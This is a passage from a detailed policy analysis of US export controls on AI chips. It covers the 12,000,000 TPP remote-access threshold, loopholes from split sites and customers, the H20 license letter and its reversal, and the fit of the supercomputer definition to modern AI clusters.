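| A Tokyo start-up rents 800, and a Shenzhen company then buys the start-up | 12.7 million after the takeover | Yes, after the takeover |
| A Chinese online shop rents 800 to recommend products | 12.7 million | No |
| The shop uses the same 800 to train a chatbot | 12.7 million | Yes |

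The size of the data center does not matter by itself. The operator could have 100,000 chips and still have no obligations under this section if all its customers were Japanese.

When the Shanghai developer expands to 800 chips, who needs the license depends on timing. If the US seller knew of the plan when it shipped the chips, the seller needed one. If the developer asks for more capacity two years after the sale, the seller has done nothing wrong, but the operator needs a license because it is changing how the chips are used. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the chips second-hand. The operator is also much better placed than the seller to know who its customers are.

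As BIS describes it, the requirement depends on what the data center does, not on which chips its Chinese customers use, so one large Chinese customer can complicate every later purchase. Once the Shanghai developer has 800 H100s, a US company that knows this may need a license to send the same data center 100 B300s, even if only a Japanese carmaker will use them.

The row with two Chinese customers is unclear because summaries of the rule describe the limit differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in another. Wiley's note uses "an entity", EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) uses "a company", and Morrison Foerster uses "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, ten Chinese companies could each rent 11 million TPP from the same operator. If it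 applies to all of them together, the operator needs a license once their total passes 12 million. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, and a careful operator would probably follow it until BIS says otherwise. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

Because of the exception for recommender systems, whether the control applies also depends on what software the customer runs. ByteDance could use rented B200s to choose videos for TikTok, which would probably be exempt, or to train a language model, which would not. The operator needs to know which of these its customer is doing, and to find out if that changes.

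Data centers that were already serving D:5 customers above the limit must get a license within 90 days of the rule's effective date, which AIAIAI.FYI gives as 17 February 2027, or stop. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions", which could make it hard to buy the new chips they need every few years. If ByteDance is still using the Norwegian chips for anything other than recommendations, this deadline applies to Nscale. A separate clause gives qualifying shipments already on their way about 30 days to arrive.

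### Splitting sites and customers

A chip designer can avoid a list-based control by making the chip slower. Similarly, a data center operator can try to avoid an end-use control by splitting its computing power between sites. The Osaka company could open a second site in Fukuoka and give the Shanghai developer 400 H100s at each, so that neither site provides more than 6.4 million TPP.

BIS anticipated this, so Section 744.24 adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. If Osaka and Fukuoka work this way, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a license. To stay below the limit, it would have to run them as separate data centers.

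How much a customer loses by splitting its chips between unlinked sites depends on what it uses them for. The chips that train a large model must constantly exchange results, so two disconnected groups of 400 are much less useful for training than one group of 800. A company that has already trained its model can run a copy at each site to answer different users, with little loss. The rule on linked sites therefore limits training much more effectively than it limits the everyday use of finished models.

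Using several operators is a more serious problem. Suppose the Shanghai developer rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies, in Japan, Norway and Canada. It has about 33 million TPP in total, but only 11 million from each operator. The three data centers do not share resources, and the operators may not know about each other. The developer could try to connect the data centers with its own software, and they might then count as linked, but the knowledge test would not apply to the operators until they found out.

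A company can get around the limit by splitting its use among subsidiaries only if the limit applies to each customer separately. ByteDance could then rent 11 million TPP through Spring and another 11 million through a second subsidiary. The ultimate-parent test makes both subsidiaries D:5 customers, but does not by itself require anyone to add their use together. BIS could close this gap by treating all companies with the same parent as one customer, or by applying the limit to the combined use of all D:5 customers.

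Some operators split their computing power for reasons other than getting around the rule. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for D:5 customers from the rest, which could make the total easier to calculate and limit one customer's effect on the operator's other purchases. The EAR bans transactions made to evade it, but a company can have sound business reasons for running two small sites, and it is hard to prove that the company did so only to avoid a license. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements, which gives their governments a reason to watch for these arrangements.

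A Chinese company can also avoid the license requirement by building a data center in the United States and using it from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. This is a large exception to a requirement that *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as covering any data center "anywhere". Delivering chips from California to Texas is not an export, so section 744.24 does not apply. US authorities can inspect a site in Texas much more easily than one in Malaysia, but the Chinese company gets the same computing power.

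### A trigger without a number

The US could already restrict some of these rentals in a quite different way. In May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement on training AI models for companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It warned that anyone who knew such a model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence might need a license to sell chips to a cloud company, change the use of chips the company already had, or provide services as a US person.

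The statement explained how existing catch-all controls applied to AI. Chinese companies were generally free to use rented chips before November 2026, as is often claimed, but not for these purposes.

The two approaches can lead to opposite results. Suppose the Shanghai developer rents 64 H100s, and its manager tells the operator by email that the model is for a military intelligence service. The open-ended control applies, but Section 744.24 doesn't, because 64 chips provide only about 1 million TPP. Now suppose the developer rents 800 chips to build a translation app, and nobody has any reason to suspect a military purpose. In that case, only Section 744.24 requires a license.

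A numerical threshold makes the rule much easier to follow in the second kind of case. An operator can count chips, but it can rarely know what a model will do, especially before anyone has trained it. A language model might translate restaurant menus and intercepted messages equally well. Under the open-ended trigger, a seller with a Chinese customer has to decide how much weight to give such possibilities, and one seller may ignore them while another refuses the sale. With a threshold, two sellers that have the same facts about the customer and its rented chips should usually reach the same answer. A threshold also makes violations easier for BIS to prove, since invoices show how many chips a customer rented but seldom why.

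The drawback of a numerical limit is that customers can stay just below it. A customer might rent 750 chips instead of 760 to avoid Section 744.24, but that would not avoid the ban on helping military intelligence, which has no minimum. Section 744.24 also treats every D:5 customer above the limit as a possible risk, including the translation company, because it uses the amount of computing power as a proxy for the purpose that worries BIS.

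Even with the number, the operator still has to make some difficult judgments, such as whether two sites are linked, who ultimately owns a customer and whether its software is a recommender system. A mistake on any of these can lead to the wrong answer even if the operator counts every chip correctly.

BIS uses both. Small rentals remain subject to the older prohibitions, and BIS can impose conditions when it grants a license. In January 2026, when it eased its policy on sales of certain chips to China, it required recipients to screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the policy also included an express reminder that end-use and end-user prohibitions still applied. A Chinese military user renting a handful of H200s would be a problem under those terms, even though the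 rental would be far below 12,000,000 TPP.

### Chips designed below the list

Section 744.24 covers only listed chips, so a chip designed to fall just below 3A090 also seems to escape it. This could matter a lot for Nvidia's H20, which is particularly good at running finished models. Each H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so 5,068 of them exceed 12,000,000. But a Japanese data center that contained only H20s would have no covered chips, and it could apparently rent 10,000 of them, almost 24 million TPP in total, to a Shanghai developer without a license under this section.

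If the developer rents 700 H100s and 1,000 H20s in the same data center, the H100s alone come to 11.1 million TPP and the whole group to 13.5 million. The H100s are covered items, so there is something to license, but the need for a license depends on whether the H20s count toward the total.

BIS has made it harder for a company to claim falsely that its chip is below the limits. Under a January 2025 rule, factories must presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under the strictest part of 3A090 unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in an April update that they can do this by, for example, relying on approved or authorized chip designers or approved packaging companies. The November rule then narrowed these options for designers in certain countries. These rules help against a Chinese designer that sends a powerful chip to a foreign factory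 and describes it as a weak one, but not with a chip like the H20, whose performance really is below the limits.

The broader catch-all controls still cover such a chip if the seller knows it will support a weapons program. BIS can also send an "is informed" letter about a particular chip, as it did for the H20, although a letter about sales to Chinese companies need not cover sales to a Japanese operator. BIS could fix the gap more generally by adding lesser chips to section 744.24, as it has done in the supercomputer rule. A data center full of H20s could then require a license, but so could one full of much more ordinary equipment, unless BIS also decided which lesser chips should count toward the 12,000,000.

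## How quickly each kind of control can be changed

The US record since 2022 only partly supports the claim that end-use controls keep up with new chips better than lists do. Supporters often say this is because BIS does not have to rewrite an end-use rule when a company changes its product. But a control can be fast because it already covers a new chip on the day it goes on sale, because an agency can issue it within days, or because the agency can drop it just as quickly.

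### When an existing rule applies to a new chip

A list applies immediately to any new chip above its limits. The October 2023 entry covered the B300 when it came out in 2025, without any action by BIS. A list is slow only for a chip below the limits, like the H20, because BIS has to amend the entry to cover it.

In principle, an end-use control avoids this delay. The supercomputer rule had been in force for about a year when Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, and it covers less powerful chips if the seller knows they are for a supercomputer in China. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), the rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet.

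IFP calculated in April 2025 that a data center would reach that level with about 2,700 H20s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million on order, worth more than $16 billion. To stay within the rule, they would have had to spread the chips over nearly 500 separate data centers (1,300,000 ÷ 2,700 = 481), which IFP thought unlikely because AI companies gain so much from concentrating their chips in one place. It also concluded from Tencent's reports that the company had probably already built a supercomputer with H20s.

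If IFP was right, many H20 sales needed a license from the start, yet roughly a million H20s were already in China by the time the government told Nvidia to stop. A chip maker may not know how each customer will arrange its chips, so the catch-all rule could apply to a new product immediately and still have little effect until the government intervened.

### How fast the government can add a restriction

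The government's quickest tool is the "is informed" letter. On 26 August 2022, the government used one to tell Nvidia that any further export of the A100 or H100 to China or Russia needed a license, "effective immediately", according to the company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). Fortune (2022) reported that AMD disclosed new restrictions on the same day as Nvidia, and that Nvidia warned it could lose up to $400 million in sales. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced the letter to a section of the EAR on military end uses and noted that BIS rarely sent such letters.

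BIS put these chips on the list on 21 October, eight weeks after the letter restricted Nvidia. The letter applied only to Nvidia, so in the meantime other companies were under the same instruction only if they had received letters of their own.

The letter worked much like a list, although its legal basis was a concern about military use. Nvidia needed a license for every sale of these chips to China, even to a hospital. According to Converge Digest (2022), the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its link to other chips. BIS used the same two conditions in the first version of 3A090, and Nvidia got around them by slowing the link. A letter with a technical threshold is therefore no harder to design around than a published list entry.

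Published rules can also take effect quickly. BIS released its October 2022 package on the 7th. According to Wilson Sonsini, a new list entry for chipmaking equipment and the end-use rule on advanced chip plants took effect that day, while the list entry for AI chips and the supercomputer rule took effect on the 21st. BIS could move this fast because it used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The remote access rule, also an interim final rule, took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection.

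The 2023 list limits took effect in a less orderly way. On 17 October, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule would take effect thirty days after publication. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders to China before then. But Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that on 23 October the government told Nvidia the new limits already applied to its data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. That was 25 days before the official date of 17 November. The government had made a list change take effect almost immediately, although it needed to notify one company directly to do so.

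### How long the gaps stayed open

For each gap, the table shows the time from the day companies could first use it, or the day it became public, to the day the government closed it.

| Gap | Open from | Closed on | What closed it | Months open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales of the A100 to China | May 2020, when the chip came out | 26 August 2022 | Letter to Nvidia | 27 |
| Chips with a slower link (A800 and H800) | 21 October 2022, when the first 3A090 took effect | 23 October 2023 | New list limits, brought forward by a notice to Nvidia | 12 |
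| Slower chips with fast memory (H20) | 17 November 2023, when the new limits took effect | 9 April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | 17 |
| High-bandwidth memory sold on its own | Mid-2024, when plans to control it leaked | December 2024 | New list entry | Nearly 6 |
| Chinese companies renting listed chips abroad | 21 October 2022, when buying them first needed a license under the list | 19 November 2026 | New end-use rule | 49 |

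The 27 months for the A100 mostly reflect when Washington decided to restrict such chips, not how long it took to act on the decision. The 12 months for the A800 and H800 measure how long the loophole existed, but the H800 itself was on sale for nearly seven months, according to IFP. The H20 probably reached customers some time after Nvidia announced it, so it too was on sale for less time than the table shows.

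The rental gap is the hardest one to assign dates to. It stayed open for 22 months if measured from January 2025, when BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule with its own limits on Chinese access through cloud services. For data centers that already had large Chinese customers, it will stay open until the 90-day deadline in February 2027, or about 52 months in all. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal, so the gap may have been narrower than most companies assumed.

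Even allowing for this, end-use controls do not appear to be faster. A list change closed the A800 and H800 gap in 12 months, while the H20 gap stayed open for 17 months despite a supercomputer rule that may already have covered many of the sales. The longest gap ended with a new end-use control. There are only a few cases, and the problems were not equally difficult, but the cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that end-use controls are generally quicker.

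### The H20 letter and its reversal

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China or any other country in Group D:5, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future", according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restrictions also covered AMD's MI308.

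The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. IFP, which had called for such a letter shortly before, later wrote that the government had found that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule, but Nvidia's filing mentions only the risk.

The letter imposed a limit on the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's finished AI chips without any rulemaking. The list still has no such limit. Nvidia reacted much as it had to the list. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2025 Nvidia said it would modify the H20 further and develop another chip for China, the B30, with a different type of memory.

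Nvidia had built H20s, and ordered parts for more, that it could no longer sell. It first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion and eventually recorded $4.5 billion, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue of $44.1 billion. It also estimated that the restriction would cost it about $8.0 billion in H20 sales the following quarter. The government presumably gave no warning because a month's notice would have let Nvidia ship some of its stock.

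The government reversed course in August 2025, four months after the letter, and granted licenses for Nvidia to ship certain H20s to certain Chinese customers. BIS also approved AMD's MI308. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government was to receive 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says officials "expressed an expectation" of 15% or more but never published a regulation requiring it.

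The license requirement stayed in place, and the chip features that had prompted it were unchanged, but the government became more willing to approve sales. Because BIS had imposed the restriction in April by writing to a company instead of drafting a regulation, it could easily relax the restriction in August by granting that company licenses. It never had to publish a rule explaining why the supercomputer risk had become acceptable.

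BIS also reversed itself on chip-design software in 2025. It told the software's makers that they needed licenses to sell it to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms. A restriction that officials can lift so easily is useful in a trade negotiation, but the other side also has good reason to bargain over it.

Nvidia's sales in China did not recover, however. The company earned only about $60 million from the H20 licenses, less than 1% of what it had expected to lose in a single quarter. According to its annual report, the Chinese government discouraged customers from buying its data center chips. By November 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data center computing in China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). China was already trying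 to rely less on foreign chips, so the letter may not be the main cause. Still, lifting a restriction after four months does not guarantee that sales will return.

### Published rules are easy to undo too

A published rule does not always last longer than a letter. BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it from 10 November, 41 days later. BIS used another final rule to suspend it (BIS, 2025), and this still took less time than the reversal on the H20, which had been controlled by letter.

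The AI Diffusion Rule lasted somewhat longer. In May 2025, four months after publishing it, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. For those 18 months, companies had to work out which parts of the text still mattered. Some became unsure whether an older requirement, from November 2023, still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS had to confirm on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

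Outsiders can follow a reversal more easily when BIS publishes it as a rule. Anyone could read what the Affiliates Rule suspension covered and when it was due to end. BIS also published a rule in January 2026 when it relaxed its policy on the H200, so Nvidia's competitors and members of Congress could see the conditions. By contrast, much of what the public knows about the H20 terms comes from Nvidia's filings and officials' remarks.

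### Was the delay caused by the tool or by politics?

Defenders of lists can reply that most of these delays happened because officials disagreed about what to restrict or had other priorities, and that they would have been just as slow with any other tool. The H20 is good evidence for this. BIS could have sent its letter at any time after November 2023, and IFP cited reports that a regulation covering the chip might already have been ready by April 2025. The Congressional Research Service also mentions reports that BIS held back export controls on China during the tariff talks that year.

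Politics also seems to have set the timing of the remote access rule, and that had little to do with whether the rule controls a use or a product. The Biden administration issued a rule covering cloud access in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it and took 18 months to replace it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that it was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that it could help the department answer its critics.

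The form of the control still matters, partly because it affects how much warning companies get. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS takes a long time to develop its rules, which can alert companies and give them time to stockpile. When plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked, Huawei bought a year's supply before the rule arrived, according to IFP. A letter, by contrast, can take effect before its recipient's customers hear of it.

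The speed of list-based controls also depends on how often BIS revises the list. After the October 2023 rule, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg cited press reports in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) that updates would come at least annually. Nvidia announced the H20 the same month the new limits took effect. A company that can respond within weeks could sell a new chip for most of a year before the next scheduled update, even if everyone in government agreed that the chip should be restricted.

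These effects are fairly small. Using a letter gained eight weeks in 2022, and the notice to Nvidia gained 25 days in 2023. Secrecy might have gained nearly six months in the case of memory. The gaps for the A800, the H20 and rented chips lasted 12 to 49 months, so most of that time probably went on noticing the problem and deciding to act.

To shorten that part of the delay, IFP proposes a technical team to advise the White House on new AI threats. IFP argues that almost a year before April 2025, AI researchers could see that chips like the H20 would matter for building advanced models. If officials had acted on this immediately, they could have closed the H20 gap after about six months instead of 17, with either a letter or a new list entry.

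## Whether end-use controls follow AI capabilities better than thresholds

Supporters of end-use controls argue that even recent chip limits measure the wrong thing, because the government's real concern is what people do with the chips. When BIS (2022) introduced the chip rules, its reasons included military planning, signals intelligence, surveillance and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Designing a warhead is just as dangerous whether it is done on a thousand slow chips or a hundred fast ones. A rule against that use could stay relevant for decades, whereas a limit of 4,800 TPP reflects what counted as a fast chip in 2022.

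The argument works for warheads because people broadly agree on what designing one means. "Training an advanced AI model" is harder to define because someone has to decide what counts as "advanced", and regulators usually do so with a number, such as the computing power of the cluster. An end-use control that relies on such a number can go out of date much as a list does.

Since 2022, AI developers have learned to get more out of each chip, moved much of their computing from training models to running them, and linked chips into far larger systems. These changes affect end-use controls and thresholds differently.

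### Getting the same ability from less computing

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a training run that needs 800 chips today would need 100 two years from now.

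The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which the company reported training in under two months on 2,048 of the slower-link H800s. V3 roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B on published tests, and Meta had trained that model a few months earlier with more than ten times as much computing.

DeepSeek's V3, which critics of chip limits often cite as proof that the limits failed, is good evidence against the 2022 limits but much weaker evidence against the 2023 ones. The 2022 limits did not reduce the H800's processing power. To match the processing power of V3's 2,048 H800s with H20s, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 (2,048 × 15,824 ÷ 2,368). Its chief executive, quoted by IFP, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

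The effect of more efficient training on a chip threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold can still keep Chinese developers behind American ones, because American companies can use the same techniques on more and better chips. But a fixed threshold can only delay access to a particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, because each improvement in training methods lets developers reach that ability with fewer or weaker chips, until they can do it with chips they can legally buy.

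DeepSeek's V3 also counts against end-use controls. The supercomputer rule was already in force when Nvidia began selling the H800, and IFP thinks DeepSeek's cluster probably breached it, but the rule did not prevent DeepSeek from training the model.

### More computing goes to running models

When BIS wrote the first chip limits, it could reasonably concentrate on training because running a finished model, called inference, used a smaller share of the computing. That share has been growing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in February 2024 that inference accounted for 40% of the use of his company's chips, up from 10% six or seven years before. Analysts cited by IFP in 2025 expected inference to use 4.5 times as much computing as training by 2026, or about 82% of the combined total.

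One reason for the shift is that newer models can work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better with more computing power. Developers now also run models as part of building them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the successful ones. Most of the attempts are ordinary inference. The H20 is well suited to this work, and IFP cites an estimate that it is about 20% faster at inference than the H100.

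A limit on arithmetic speed misses much of this, but a list can include other measures. IFP suggested adding memory bandwidth in April 2025, and nine months later BIS (2026) used it in its policy for reviewing license applications for China. A chip can get case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This shows that officials can write a memory test, although 3A090 still has none for finished AI chips.

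The shift to inference may be worse for an end-use control that names training. Suppose a Shanghai developer rents chips in Norway, uses an existing model to write ten million worked solutions to programming problems, and sends the text home. It then trains a new model on the text with the chips it has in China. Much of the valuable computing happened in Norway, but none of it was training. A rule on training would miss it unless BIS stretched "training" to cover running a model.

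The remote access rule avoids this problem by depending very little on use. It covers computing power for any purpose except commercial recommendations. Apart from that exception, the operator only has to know how much computing power the customer gets and where the customer's parent company is based.

The uses that worry officials can also change. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, as central to the current debate over US controls. An automated researcher would spend much of its time reading, writing code and planning experiments, all of which is inference. A list of dangerous uses based on BIS's reasons in 2022 would probably have omitted this use, just as the first list of controlled chips omitted the H20.

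### Linking many weaker chips

IFP points out that the 1.3 million H20s on order in April 2025 were over six times the number of chips in Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis. Their combined arithmetic throughput, though, equaled that of only about 195,000 H100s, close to the 200,000 chips Colossus had at the time. Under the 2023 limits, buyers needed more than six H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of one H100, but the limits did not cap how many they could order.

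The largest systems have kept growing. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that Musk's AI business was approaching 1.44 million chips in operation. Clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centers because of limits on power and cooling, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join sites in different regions. If this networking equipment spreads, a company with many weak chips in several buildings should also find it easier to use them together.

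End-use controls have an advantage over chip thresholds because they can count the computing power of a whole system. Entry 3A090 applies to each chip separately, so a buyer can make up for using chips below its threshold by ordering more of them. Under an end-use control, replacing one fast chip with seven slow ones leaves the total about the same, so designing a slower chip does not help avoid the control. This holds only if the control covers slow chips and defines the system sensibly. The remote access rule fails the first condition because it covers only listed chips. The supercomputer rule covers weaker chips, but its definition of a system fits AI poorly.

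### What counts as a supercomputer

The supercomputer rule's computing limits are usually given as 100 petaflops for 64-bit operations and 200 petaflops for 32-bit operations. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, or 1,000 teraflops. The volume limit is 41,600 cubic feet, which is 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high, according to a note to the definition. A square room with that floor area would be 80 feet on each side. The volume can include the empty space between racks and adjacent floors of the same building.

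These numbers make more sense for scientific computing than for AI. BIS was worried about China's progress toward exascale machines, which run at 1,000 petaflops or more, and their use in simulating weapons. It had been adding Chinese supercomputing organizations to the Entity List since 2015, when it listed four that it linked to nuclear explosive activities. Scientists who simulate explosions usually want 64-bit precision, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps.

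AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and Nvidia has cut the 64-bit speed of its China chips. The H20 runs at only about 1 teraflop at 64 bits, so it would take around 100,000 of them to reach the 64-bit limit of 100 petaflops. In practice, whether a cluster of H20s counts as a supercomputer depends on the 32-bit limit.

Nvidia lists two speeds for the H20 that could be called 32-bit: 44 teraflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 74 in TF32, a format that takes in 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. IFP based its estimate of about 2,700 chips on the TF32 figure. The definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" petaflops, and engineers normally use "single precision" for the ordinary format, so the lower speed is probably the safer reading. Which speed is used makes a large difference to IFP's case.

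| | If TF32 counts (74 teraflops) | If only ordinary 32-bit counts (44 teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| H20s needed to reach 200 petaflops | 2,703 | 4,546 |
| Space they take up in IFP's layout | About 15,300 cubic feet | About 25,700 cubic feet |
| Separate clusters needed to keep 1.3 million H20s below the limit | About 480 | About 290 |
| Time to train Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on a cluster just below the limit | 113 to 253 days | 67 to 151 days |

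### Whether Chinese companies breached the rule

IFP's argument from the size of the orders holds up on either reading. Even if 290 clusters would have been enough, it is hard to believe that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would all have split their chips so finely unless they were deliberately complying with the US rule.

IFP's evidence about Tencent's earlier chips is weaker. IFP infers that Tencent used H20s to train its language model Hunyuan-Large, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it on 2,700 chips would have taken four to nine months, and IFP thinks it would have been close to nine, since real clusters run well below their peak speed. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months, so IFP concludes Tencent probably used a bigger cluster.

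With 4,546 chips the same calculation gives 67 to 151 days. (Those figures also appear in an IFP footnote, which suggests that IFP used the lower speed in an earlier version.) Even 151 days is a plausible length for a training run, so Tencent could have trained the model on a cluster just within the law. The link to H20s is also uncertain. Tencent's published code mentions the chip, but the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later and usually much smaller stage of training. IFP does cite an independent analysis that reached the same conclusion about the H20s.

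The claim about DeepSeek depends even more on the choice of number format. The H800 matches the H100's speed of about 67 teraflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 495 in TF32. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s therefore reaches 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is comfortably within the legal limit, but just over 1,000 in TF32, which is about five times the limit.

The government's April 2025 letter to Nvidia left these questions open and the definition unchanged. By Nvidia's account, the letter cited only a risk, and it identified the chips by their memory and link speeds, so Nvidia did not have to work out how many petaflops each customer was assembling.

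A company in Nvidia's position could answer IFP that TF32 does not count, that it did not know how its customers would arrange their racks, or that a large order could be spread across many small sites. The last argument is weak for an order of 1.3 million chips. The TF32 argument is a serious legal one, but BIS could remove it by adding a sentence to the definition.

### A definition that AI has outgrown

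Uncertainty about whether TF32 counts matters more for better chips. BIS now considers applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, and the H200 has the same 32-bit and TF32 speeds as the H100. Reaching 200 petaflops takes about 400 H200s if TF32 counts and nearly 3,000 if it does not. That is a difference of more than a factor of seven, compared with 1.7 for the H20.

A chip maker could also design around the definition. Just as Nvidia cut 64-bit arithmetic from the H800, a designer could remove TF32 and most of the ordinary 32-bit circuits while keeping full speed at 16 and 8 bits. A data center could then hold tens of thousands of these chips and train large models without counting as a "supercomputer". TPP is much harder to design around in this way because it takes the highest score across all the formats a chip supports.

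An operator could also get around the volume limit by spacing the racks farther apart. IFP's layout, scaled up to 4,546 H20s, fills about 25,700 of the 41,600 cubic feet. Giving each rack about 65% more room would spread the cluster over more than 41,600 cubic feet, and no section of that size would reach 200 petaflops. The extra floor space and cable would cost very little compared with the chips. IFP also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether cooling equipment counts and how much floor space is reasonable, so two engineers could measure the same hall and get different volumes.

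The volume limit hardly matters for newer chips, because they pack so much computing into a small space. According to NVIDIA, a site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips provides 80 exaflops in TF32, or 2,000 teraflops per chip. At that speed, 100 chips, which fill less than two racks, reach 200 petaflops. The definition can therefore cover a tiny cluster of new chips but miss a very large cluster of old ones spread through a big building.

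BIS avoided this mistake in the remote access rule, which counts linked data centers together however far apart they are. That approach suits the networks Shilov describes, and BIS could use it to replace the cubic-foot limit in the older rule.

### How soon 12,000,000 TPP will be a small cluster

The limit is already low by the standards of large AI developers. Nvidia rates a single rack of 72 Rubin chips at 2,520 petaflops for training with 4-bit numbers and 3,600 for inference. Multiplying by the bit length gives 10.1 million or 14.4 million TPP, depending on which figure BIS would accept. One rack may therefore exceed the limit, and two do. Exceeding it with H100s takes 95 servers.

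The Noetra consortium plans a site in Japan with 382 of these racks, according to *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026). On the lower rating, the site would have about 3.85 billion TPP, so a Chinese customer could rent only about 0.3% of it before the operator needed a license. SpaceXAI's 1.44 million chips would have about 1,900 times the TPP limit even if all of them were only H100s.

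BIS has used a higher figure for a different purpose. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under a license exception for low amounts of computing. That exception was not meant for Chinese customers, so BIS could consistently set a stricter limit for them. Still, BIS now calls less than half of what it recently treated as a low amount "significant", and chips have become faster since.

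As hardware improves, a fixed limit catches more ordinary business. Two racks could soon be a normal rental for a Chinese bank or car maker that wants to run a customer service model for its foreign branches. Chip limits have the same problem. In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that the rule's controls covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size", including older chips already in service around the world. The association wants to sell those chips, but it is right that fixed limits come to cover ordinary products as those products improve.

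Better training methods, by contrast, loosen the limit in practice because they reduce the computing needed to train a model. A customer with 757 H100s, just within the limit, could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in a little over five months, assuming the same efficiency. If the computing needed has fallen as fast since V3 came out in December 2024 as it did up to 2023, the same customer could now train an equally good model in about three weeks. The limit is becoming both too strict for ordinary customers and too loose for the most worrying ones, and neither raising nor lowering it solves both problems.

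### Defining a use by its purpose

BIS could try to avoid these numbers by describing the forbidden purpose in words. The remote access rule partly does the reverse, describing a permitted purpose in its exception for commercial recommender systems. But large recommender systems run on many of the same chips as language models. Meta bought extra Nvidia chips while expanding video recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, and the spare capacity later helped it train language models, as Mark Zuckerberg explained in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Meta didn't have to misstate the chips' original purpose to use them this way later.

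The two uses are also getting harder to distinguish. A company might train a language model to read product reviews and recommend items, then use the same model to write software. Lawyers would have to decide whether the exception covers the training, the later use, or both. An exception written in 2020 would have been easier to apply, because companies mostly used separate models to recommend products and generate text.

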